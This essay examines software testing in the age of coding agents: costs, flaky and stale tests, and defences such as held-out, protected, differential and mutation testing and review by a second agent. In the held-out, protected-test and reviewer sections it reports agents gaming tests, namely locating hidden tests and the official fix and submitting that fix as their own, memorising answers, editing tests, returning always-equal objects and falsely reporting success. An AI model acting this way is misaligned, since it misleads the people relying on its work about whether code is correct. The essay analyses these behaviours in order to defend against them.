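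SQLite's developers seem to put a similar share of their effort into testing. SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, quoted in Willison (2025), says the team probably spends half its time writing new tests. He says the tests have reduced bugs to a trickle and let the team make major changes quickly, confident that nothing has broken.

### Writing tests and deciding what is correct

Agents have greatly reduced the cost of writing test code. SQLite's developers worked intensely for ten months, from September 2008 to July 2009, to reach full MC/DC coverage. Griffith, in *The Testing Techniques We Couldn't Afford (Until Now)*, argues that when developers cost $150 an hour, most teams could not afford thorough tests, which would have doubled or tripled the amount of code they wrote. At that rate, ten months of full-time work by one developer would cost about $250,000. Griffith reports that an agent can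 now spend 15 minutes writing a set of property-based tests that would have taken a person days or weeks.

Setting up the conditions for a test, which could once take a lot of effort, has also become easier. Warne (2026), in *with claude less coding more testing*, gives the example of a job that runs only at midnight. Claude can temporarily change the program so that the job runs one minute after startup, and Warne can then watch it work. Warne now writes much less code but spends part of the time saved understanding and testing what Claude has written.

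Agents appear to add more tests than people. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits touched test files, compared with 13% of other commits. This could mean that projects with many tests use agents more. Milanese and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pull requests of the same size within the same project, using 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Across all projects, 60.1% of pull requests involving an agent changed tests, compared with 59.4% of the others. Among pull requests of the same size in the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times higher when an agent was involved.

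Griffith writes, "Product code is nearly free. Test code is even cheaper than that." This is probably close to true for typing the code, but it leaves out deciding what the program should do. In the online shop, an agent could take seconds to write a test that applies the delivery threshold before vouchers, or one that applies it afterwards, but someone who knows the business still has to choose between them.

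Griffith answers that the more advanced techniques don't need a list of correct results. For example, a property-based test can check that sorting a list keeps all its items without knowing the right order. This saves some work, but somebody still has to choose the properties, and a property such as "the fee is never negative" doesn't settle the question about vouchers.

People also have to decide whether a failed test has found a real bug. When agents make it easier to check code, people have more reports to read. Luu says that the developer Dennis Snell lost a day to security reports that Anthropic had generated with its Mythos model and sent to Snell's employer. Some described real vulnerabilities, but many were worthless.

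Agents can do much of this sorting. Luu found that almost any reasonable measure reduced false reports, such as having several agents independently try to reproduce a bug or asking for a video of it. Using a weaker model than Mythos, he got a steady supply of bugs with no known false reports. This saves people time but requires more computing and model usage.

Even if agents could do all the testing without any human effort, a team would save only the effort it had been spending on testing. A team that spent 55% of its effort on testing, as Centaur did, could put 2.2 times as much effort into development. A team that spent 20% could put in only 1.25 times as much. The teams that tested least would therefore gain the least speed, though they may have more to gain in quality.

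### Computing time and tokens

Agents run tests more often, and they haven't reduced the machine time each run takes. The average Rails application in Semaphore's data took 6 minutes and 36 seconds to build and test. At that rate, a team that merges 500 changes a day and tests each one once would use 55 hours of machine time a day, which three machines could handle. A full run of TH3 before a release takes 12 to 24 hours on one processor core. Running it 500 times a day would keep 250 to 500 cores busy around the clock.

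SQLite's developers avoid this the same way Centaur did. Before submitting a change, they typically run about 305,000 quick test cases, which take a few minutes. The full suites have to pass only before a release. The fuzzer that runs 500 million cases a day uses only about 16 cores.

Measuring how good the tests are can take longer than running them. To compute a mutation score for SQLite, a script changes one branch instruction at a time and runs the tests on each altered copy. There are more than 20,000 branches with two changes each, and a run can take five minutes:

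20,000 × 2 × 5 minutes = 200,000 minutes, or about 139 days

In practice it is faster, because each run stops at the first failure and the tests catch many of the changes within seconds. The developers can also limit the script to recently changed code. Still, Griffith's suggestion that mutation testing could become routine needs qualifying, because an agent can analyse the results and write the missing tests, but it doesn't shorten the runs.

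Mathematical tools can require a lot of memory. In Luu's Zstd experiment, many runs that used the theorem prover ACL2 failed because they needed more than 192 gibibytes.

Coding agents add a cost for model tokens that human testers didn't have, and this cost grows because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. If a test run prints 20,000 tokens and the agent then takes 50 more steps, the model processes that output 50 times, or a million tokens in total. Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, but each resend still adds to the cost. This is another reason Carlini had the tests print only a few lines and save the rest in a file.

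Luu measured this effect for a testing skill that came with Hegel, a property-based testing library. The skill's instructions took up more than 20,000 tokens. Using the skill raised the cost of a run by 26% at medium reasoning effort and 41% at the higher setting, compared with giving agents the library alone. The success rate was slightly lower, though this could have been chance.

Much of the increase came from repeatedly processing the instructions. At medium effort, this added an average of 900,000 tokens to each run, equivalent to reading the instructions roughly 40 times. At the higher setting, it added 1.8 million. Over 99% of these tokens were billed at the reduced price for repeated text, but they still raised the cost by 16% at medium effort and 18% at the higher setting. The skill also made agents do more work. They wrote more tests to check that invalid data didn't crash the program,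 which they already tested more than enough, but few for the parts where they tended to make mistakes.

A tool's output can have the same effect. Agents that used Kani, which checks properties of Rust code, cost noticeably more than most, apparently because they kept rereading its long reports.

There is little data on how much of an agent's total cost comes from reading test results. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, about 90% of the tokens used in Cursor, an AI code editor, are input. That figure combines test output with source code and documentation, so it does not show how much comes from tests.

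### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on the time of day or on which of two operations finishes first. The more tests a suite has, the more likely a run is to include a false failure. If each test fails wrongly once in 10,000 runs, a suite of 100 tests will have a false failure in about 1% of its runs. With 10,000 tests, the figure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

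People often recognise a flaky test and run it again. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions may treat the failure as real and start changing correct code to fix it. If the test then happens to pass, the agent will treat the pass as evidence that its change worked. Engineers can tell agents to repeat a failed test before acting on the failure, but this takes more time and makes it easier to dismiss a real intermittent bug.

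Agents can help to repair flaky tests. In *Tag Archives*, Warne describes a team that made its integration tests ten times faster by running many of them in parallel, but some became flaky. Claude helped to remove almost all of the flakiness, though Warne made some mistakes. This is only one team's experience, but finding such faults involves repeatedly running tests and comparing results, which suits an agent well. If asked, agents may therefore be able to reduce the work that flaky tests create.

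### Keeping tests up to date

Every test is also code that someone has to maintain. If the shop raises its free delivery threshold from €50 to €60, all tests that expect free delivery at €50 will fail, and someone must update them. An agent can do this quickly because the failures show it where to look.

Other tests will keep passing but stop checking what they were written to check. Suppose a test for an order just below the threshold uses a basket of €49.99. It will still pass after the change because the shop still charges for delivery at that price, but €49.99 is no longer close to the threshold, so the test would miss a bug that gave free delivery at €59.

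Agents often miss tests like this. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) compared how agents and developers updated tests after changes to real projects. In one example from a library for reading web pages, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all used a Claude Sonnet model, and none updated a test that still passed but had become outdated. Only Codex repaired all the failing tests and tried to add a new one. It found two of the failures only when it ran the full suite, because it had not worked out that the change would affect another part of the library.

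Even when updating tests was the whole task, the best agent that Wang and colleagues tested failed about a quarter of the time.

Milanese and colleagues found that agents shift the balance from maintaining tests to adding them. Compared with other pull requests of the same size in the same project, those involving an agent had 50% to 58% higher odds of adding tests, depending on the context. Their odds of modifying existing tests were 24% to 30% lower, and their odds of deleting tests were 23% to 49% lower.

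The raw counts differ in the same direction as the more careful comparison, although they mix projects with different habits. Pull requests involving agents added 130,067 test methods and modified 57,858, or 2.2 new ones for each modified one. Other pull requests added 266,954 and modified 336,752, or 0.8 new ones for each modified one.

One possible explanation is that developers give agents more work on new features, which need new tests. Another is that agents add a test beside an old one because this is easier than understanding what the old one was for. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show who wrote each line when a person and an agent worked on the same pull request. But if the pattern continues, suites will grow faster and fewer people will know why a particular test exists.

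Some of the extra work comes before a change is merged. In Haque and colleagues' data, tests from the first version of a pull request needed further changes in 59% of Devin's pull requests, 45% of Copilot's and 4% of Codex's. Either agents or people could have made these later changes. Codex's low figure may have more to do with how people used it, since they usually merged or closed its pull requests within minutes.

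People still seem to do much of the maintenance after code is merged. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues, which found that files written by agents received less frequent maintenance than files written by people, and that human developers did most of the maintenance. They also cite an older study by Tufano and colleagues, which found that design problems in tests usually date from the first version and that developers rarely remove them. Both results suggest that a badly designed test can take up developers' time for years, even if it was quick to write.

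Deleting tests could reduce this computing and upkeep, but it is risky because a test that looks redundant may be the only one that checks an old bug fix. SQLite's developers don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would have caught it, and Centaur kept such tests forever. Both projects therefore run and maintain more tests instead of deciding which ones they can do without.

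### Test suites as assets

A test suite that is expensive to build can be very valuable to the next person who needs software with the same behaviour. The Bun port cost about $165,000 and the C compiler just under $20,000, and both would have cost much more if the developers had needed to write the tests first.

Willison's *11 posts tagged “conformance-suites”* collects several similar examples. In February 2026, Andreas Kling described moving part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a new web browser, from C++ to Rust. Claude Code and Codex translated about 25,000 lines in two weeks, with Kling directing them through hundreds of small prompts. He estimated the work would have taken him several months by hand. The project could use Test262 and could also compare the output of the two versions, which Kling required to be identical byte for byte. He reported no regressions.

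Drew Breunig created whenwords, a small library that turns times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". He published a specification and a set of tests but no code, so the library's test-to-code ratio is undefined. Users give the specification and tests to a coding agent, which writes the library in whatever programming language they need.

The same tests can help a competitor copy a product. Willison argues that a thorough suite is now enough for agents to rebuild an open-source library from scratch, perhaps in another language. This could hurt companies that publish their code but charge for some uses of it. In *Open Source in the age of AI*, O'Nolan writes that maintainers have tried to discourage copying by adopting stricter licences or keeping parts of a project, such as the tests, private. O'Nolan founded the publishing platform Ghost and says its competitor Substack has copied large pieces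 of Ghost's code.

The company tldraw makes a drawing library whose code anyone can read but which requires a paid licence for commercial products. In February 2026, someone at tldraw jokingly proposed moving its tests to a private repository. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, first reported the proposal as a serious response to AI copying, then corrected the post. The maintainer explained that separating the tests from the code would slow the team down, and that the company's value lay in making good product decisions. The episode is therefore better evidence of why a company would keep its tests public than of a trend towards hiding them.

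SQLite's developers keep an important test suite, TH3, private. Anyone can use the database for any purpose, but TH3 requires a paid licence. The developers began TH3 in 2008 and designed it to meet aviation standards, after manufacturers of aircraft electronics became interested in SQLite. Copying by AI therefore can't have been the original reason for keeping it private. An outsider who changes SQLite can run the older public suite, which has more than 51,000 test cases, but can't check the new version to the same standard without buying a licence.

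Keeping tests private could become more attractive if agents keep making code cheaper to produce. But outside contributors and their agents can't run the private tests before submitting a change, so the maintainers have to find and explain more of the failures themselves.

Hiding the tests may not stop a determined competitor either, because anyone who can run the original program can compare its output with the copy's. The competitor would still have to discover which inputs matter, and people have spent many years working that out for projects such as SQLite.

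## Ways to close the gaps

SQLite's developers keep their most thorough tests private. A team can also hide some tests from its own agents, which is one of several ways to find faults that the visible tests miss.

### Held-out tests

The team runs held-out tests only after the agent says it has finished. Code written only to pass the visible tests will usually fail some of the held-out ones.

Held-out tests must check only what the agent could have learned from its instructions. For example, some web services return an error when a user tries to delete something that no longer exists, while others report success. A test can fairly require one of these only if the specification does. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) used one agent to propose extra hidden tests for 56 web services and another to compare the proposals with the specifications. The second agent rejected 113 proposals as unsupported.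 Adding 640 tests to the original 7,250 reduced the share of services on which GPT-5.5 passed every test from 55.4% to 28.6%. The effect was large partly because the researchers had chosen extra tests that each exposed a bug in their own version of a service.

Leaving the tests out of the project folder may not be enough to hide them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a bug in the automation tool Ansible. The official fix and the hidden tests were elsewhere in the same container. The agent found both, ran the tests and submitted the official fix as its own.

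*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses a safer design. A separate container receives a copy of the agent's work, rebuilds the program from its source code and runs the hidden tests. The program runs under an account without access to the expected answers, so the agent's code can't look them up during grading.

### What each reported failure gives away

An agent that learns why it failed a hidden test can fix the code for that test alone, so the test stops being independent evidence. How quickly this happens depends on how much the agent learns.

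Take the shop that checks its prices on randomly drawn orders. It needs about 3,000 passes to be 95% confident that a single finished program gets fewer than 0.1% of orders wrong. Now suppose an agent may submit up to 100 versions, stops at the first one that passes, and hears only "pass" or "fail". Before that first pass, it has learned nothing except that every earlier version failed. The shop can therefore keep its 95% confidence by dividing the 5% risk among the 100 versions, which takes N orders, where:

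100 × (1 − 0.001)^N = 0.05

This gives N ≈ 7,600. For 10,000 submissions, the shop would need only about 12,200 orders. But no such formula applies if each report contains the failed orders and their correct prices, because the agent can copy the answers into a table.

The calculation is harder when the agent continues after a success. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that proposes several changes per round and learns only which one, if any, the evaluator accepted. With eight proposals a round, two acceptances in the first nine rounds could happen in 36 × 8² = 2,304 ways. Each of these histories could lead to different proposals in round ten, so the paper's method divides the permitted risk of error among all the possible histories and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In trials with a small model improving a classifier,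 the method accepted no false improvements, whereas up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were false improvements. The final classifiers were about equally good.

In practice, reuse often does less harm than the worst case suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions in which entrants could see a public ranking as they worked. The final rankings, based on separate data, showed little sign of substantial overfitting. However, a ranking reveals far less than a list of failed tests with the right answers.

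In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) let agents see the scoring data, including those answers, but not change it. Codex (with GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (with Opus 4.8) each made three attempts at a program that identifies Quran verses in imperfect transcripts of recitations. Codex's programs made about a tenth as many errors as Claude's, largely because each contained between 19 and 41 memorised verse numbers, while Claude's contained none.

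The researchers then added a held-out set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The memorising stopped, but since they made all four changes at once, it isn't clear which mattered most. Codex's programs were better than Claude's at finding and dividing verses in the held-out recordings, so its earlier memorising didn't mean it couldn't write a general solution.

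Reporting only "fail" keeps the tests independent but gives the agent little information about what to fix. When DeepSeek V4 Pro could check its services this way, it completed 7 of the 56 tasks in *BackendForge*, up from 2 without the checks. In one run, it failed nine checks, had no more fixes to try and submitted the service anyway.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did 4 to 5 percentage points better when they could see tests for behaviour that earlier requests had established. A team will probably do best to show agents the regression tests and hide a smaller set for the final check. If a hidden test fails and the agent needs the details to fix the bug, the team can move that test to the visible suite and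 write a new hidden one.

### Protected tests

An agent can read and run a protected test but can't change it. The team can enforce this by making the test files read-only or by restoring the original tests before the final run. The test runner and its settings need the same protection, because an agent that can't edit a test might still skip it.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, agents did as well on ordinary tasks with read-only tests as with full access. Making tests read-only worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them. But it didn't stop models from writing special cases or returning objects that counted as equal to anything. It also wouldn't have stopped Codex from memorising its verse numbers, which it did without touching the scoring program.

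Some tests have to change when the requirements do. If the shop raises its free delivery threshold to €60, an agent can propose new expected values, and a person can approve them after checking that the threshold has changed. This takes little time for a few dozen tests of prices and permissions. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* calls it unrealistic to expect people to review every test that agents write, so a team has to choose which ones to protect.

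The main benefit of protecting a test is that an agent can't quietly change it to accept code that breaks a requirement. A protected test can still be wrong or incomplete.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, a trusted program supplies the correct outputs, as GCC did for Carlini's agents. The team only has to supply inputs, so it can check far more cases than it could write by hand.

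If the online shop replaces an old pricing system, it can run last year's million orders through both versions and compare the prices. Each difference is either a bug in one version or an intended change. Zeng and colleagues do something similar for tasks in which an agent moves an old application to newer software. They record how the original behaves, adjust the recordings for changes the instructions describe, and replay them against the new version. In tasks about speeding up software libraries, the output usually has to match the original bit for bit.

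The method can't detect a bug that both programs share. If the old system also charged for delivery on orders of exactly €50, all million prices could match. It also can't test a new feature, such as gift cards, that the old system lacks. A second program by the same agent is a poor substitute for a trusted one because it often has the same bugs.

Agents don't always make good use of a comparison. Zeng and colleagues tested nine models on these long tasks in November 2026, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed all the steps in only 18.5% of its attempts. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking the work against their own expectations, even though many steps came with sample tests or a command for comparing outputs with a trusted program. Running the comparison automatically is therefore safer than leaving it to the agent.

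### Property-based testing and fuzzing

Property-based testing and fuzzing need only an input generator and a rule such as "the delivery fee is never negative", not a second program. In fuzzing, the rule is often just that the program mustn't crash.

The choice of generator matters a great deal. Suppose the shop receives orders as files. Each file starts with a fixed four-byte marker and ends with a two-byte checksum, a number calculated from the other bytes to detect damage. The program rejects any file in which either is wrong. For a file of random bytes, the chance that both are right is:

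1/256⁴ × 1/256² ≈ 1 in 281 trillion

A fuzzer running at a million files a second would take about nine years on average to get one order past these checks. In the first day, it would report billions of successful tests without running the code that calculates prices.

A structured generator chooses a basket and a customer, then writes a file with the correct marker and checksum. Every file now reaches the pricing code, so checking the rule would soon expose the −€5 delivery fee for members with large orders. Random bytes are still useful for testing whether the program rejects damaged files safely.

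The rule can also be too weak. If the threshold for free delivery changes from "at least €100" to "more than €100", a non-member who spends exactly €100 pays €10 for delivery, and a rule that only forbids negative charges misses the error. A rule that states the threshold would detect it, but only if the generator tries exactly €100. If basket prices are spread evenly from €0 to €200 in whole cents, 1,000 random baskets have about a 5% chance of including one at that price. Good generators therefore deliberately include values at and next to each limit.

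Agents can help find the rules. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) gives an agent a to-do list for finding bugs in Python packages. The agent reads the code, proposes properties the code is supposed to have, tests the most promising ones on generated inputs and reports any failures. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) derives the properties from specifications. This should be safer, because an agent that relies on faulty code might turn the fault into a rule.

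Luu has used fuzzing on real projects and reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that a fuzzer written by a language model usually finds real bugs within minutes, many of them serious. In his experience, fuzzing also finds more bugs than asking a model to look for them, finds them sooner and produces fewer false reports. But as of June 2026, he found that these fuzzers missed basic cases that even a hasty human author would cover. They varied the inputs poorly and rarely combined the conditions that together trigger a bug. Such fuzzers can quickly improve a poorly tested project, but a team that relies on one as its main check also needs a way to find out what it misses.

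### Mutation testing as a routine

Mutation testing gives a team a list of tests to write, one for each planted bug that the existing tests missed. In *Your Tests Pass. So What?*, harryfloyd gives this list to Claude Code as a work order.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* reports that planting bugs exposed a gap in the tests for an analytics dashboard. One file had 100% statement coverage, yet the tests missed 13 planted bugs. The file had no unit tests of its own. A large test of the whole application ran its code without checking what each part produced.

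An agent can also write the wrong test for a deliberately inserted bug that no test caught. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of code that acts when a priority is at least 2. The tool changes this to "more than 2", and no test fails. The agent could easily add a test that requires action at exactly 2, but if the original code was wrong and the changed version was right, that test would require the wrong behavior. The agent needs to look up the requirement or ask someone before adding the test.

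Time is the other difficulty. Trail of Bits calculates that running a five-minute suite on each of 1,000 mutants takes 83 hours. A team can save much of this time by running a small set of relevant tests first. Suppose these take ten seconds per mutant and catch 800 of them. The first pass takes less than three hours and the full suite takes about 17 hours on the remaining 200, so the total falls to roughly 19 hours. The tool can also skip subtle changes to a line if deleting the whole line made no test fail.

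In November 2026, Thoughtworks' *Mutation testing* (2026) moved mutation testing from "Trial" to "Adopt", the consultancy's strongest recommendation. It advises teams to limit runs to recently changed code or selected parts of a program.

### Mutation testing at Meta

Meta has used language models to plant more realistic bugs. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants bugs modeled on past privacy faults and then writes tests to catch them. In the last two months of 2024, the system processed 10,795 classes (units of code) in products including WhatsApp and Instagram. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests failed to catch. It classified about half of these as behaving differently from the original code, and it wrote 571 new tests.

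Of the 571 tests, 277 did not increase line coverage, so a tool that selected tests by coverage alone would have discarded them. In organised trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Acceptance shows that engineers found the tests reasonable, but the study doesn't report how many bugs the tests later caught.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for bugs in a change before it is merged into the main code. A model reads the change, infers its purpose and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants those bugs in the old code and writes tests that pass on the original version but fail on the versions with planted bugs. It then runs the tests on the proposed change. A failure means the change has altered some existing behaviour, perhaps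 by mistake.

The system found such a failure in 7.9% of the changes for which it wrote tests, compared with at most 3.6% for tests that Meta's older tools had written without seeing the change. Many failures reflect changes that the engineer intended, so automated checks filter the failures first, which reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%.

In September and October 2025, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether a detected change was intentional. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes, so asking about five changes for each real bug found seems worthwhile. The computing burden is harder to judge. Becker and colleagues say the method inherently requires a lot of computation, and Meta runs it overnight on spare machines, only for changes that another model has flagged as risky.

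### Review by a second agent

A second agent can read the requirements, the code and the command log without seeing the first agent's reasoning, as Bun's reviewers did. It can notice a special case for one test input, or three copies of the same function, even when every test passes.

Model reviewers can also miss a lot of cheating. In October 2025, Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in records of agents that had passed impossible tests. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles. On tasks from larger projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Newer models may do better, but some of the missed cases had a plausible excuse that could also fool a person. In one case, the task was to make a program prefer the new name of a database setting, but a faulty test required it to prefer the old one. The agent followed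 the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". The reviewer accepted the excuse, although the change was the opposite of what the task required.

A reviewer should compare the code with the requirements before reading the agent's explanation. Repeating the review can also help. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, a second review of the same dashboard found a problem the first had missed. Luu gets better results when he gives reviewing agents different roles, including contrarian.

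Extra reviews add less when the reviewers are copies of one model, because they may overlook the same faults.

### Feedback from production

Users find gaps that nobody on the team thought of. Luu built a pipeline at work that starts with a customer's support chat or email. An agent tries to fix the reported bug and submits the fix for human review. It also tries to improve the tests so that they would catch the bug if it returned, and perhaps similar bugs that no customer has reported. Luu says the fixes have had no known false positives. He is less enthusiastic about the new tests, which find real bugs but leave a lot of room for improvement.

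In the online shop, a good response to the complaint about the €50 order would also test the values around every other threshold in the program.

Complaints are a biased sample of errors, since a customer who is wrongly charged for delivery may write to the shop, but one who wrongly gets it free probably won't. Logs and automatic checks of real orders can reveal some of the errors that customers don't report.

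Releasing a new version to a few users first limits the damage a bug can do, but it detects rare bugs slowly. A shop with a million orders a year gets about 2,740 a day. If 1% of them go through the new version and a bug affects one order in 1,000, the bug will appear about once every 36 days. A team that releases new code every day would usually replace that version before anyone saw the bug.

### Shipping without human review

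StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to company systems, has combined several of these methods to replace human code review. Its AI team started in July 2025 with three people. After agents began taking shortcuts to pass ordinary tests, the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often stores them outside the code that the agents work on. A language model judges the results because much of the software uses AI and has no single correct output. The team's main measure is the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

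The agents also built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services. The team can use them to run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits or damaging real accounts. An imitation could be wrong, so the team tests each one with the public libraries that developers use to connect to the real service. This is a form of differential testing, though it only covers what those libraries do.

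Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but effective. He saw demonstrations in October 2025 and was most impressed by the imitation services. His main doubt is the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on model usage for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. jmason.ie (2026) also questions the cost and raises concerns about how much bad code the process will produce, especially in a security product.

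Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. If the writer and the tester have the same blind spots, more scenarios won't necessarily help. The article also raises the question of who would be liable if an error no person had seen let an intruder in. Customers have no accepted way to judge a satisfaction score, and standard software contracts still disclaim responsibility, as they did when people reviewed the code.

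For this kind of product, a high score can also hide a serious failure. If 9,990 of 10,000 attempts have the correct outcome, the score is 99.9%, but the other ten might include a former employee who still has access. A rule that former employees must never get in would be a better check than an average.

Luu is comfortable with shipping unreviewed code because he saw it work at the chip maker Centaur. He says that companies unwilling to risk giving up review often ship far more bugs already, which is a fair objection to treating review as proof of quality. But Centaur relied on professional testers, while StrongDM had three people and an AI judge. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it doesn't show how reliable the software is because he gives no defect rate.

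### Which method suits which problem

| Method | Accidental damage | Fitting to visible tests | Deliberate gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Catch it late, after the agent has finished | Very useful | Useful if the agent can't reach them |
| Protected tests | Keep old requirements in force | Little help | Prevent edits to tests but not special cases |
| Differential testing | Very useful if a trusted program exists | Useful with new inputs | Useful if the agent's program can't call the trusted one |
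| Property-based testing and fuzzing | Find cases nobody thought of | Useful, since inputs keep changing | Weak if the agent can loosen the rule |
| Mutation testing | Shows where damage would go unnoticed | Finds cases to add | Exposes tests that check nothing |
| Second agent | Can spot poor design | Can spot special cases | Misses some plausible excuses |
| Production feedback | Finds what other checks missed | Same | Same, if someone notices |

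Most tests should be visible to the agent and run on every change, because speed matters more than secrecy for catching accidental damage. Mutation testing can then show which parts of the program those tests don't protect.

To catch code that fits only the visible tests, a team needs to run it on inputs the agent hasn't seen. Generating these inputs automatically takes the least work if the team can state a rule the output must satisfy or has a trusted program to compare against. Otherwise, someone must write held-out examples and replace them as the agent learns their answers.

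What the agent can read and change matters most in preventing deliberate gaming. Hidden tests are little use if the agent can open the file, however many there are, and the agent can get around a rule about prices if it can rewrite the rule. The online shop could show its agents the ordinary tests, generate new test baskets every night, store a few dozen complete orders where the agents can't read them, and require a person's approval for any change to the expected prices.
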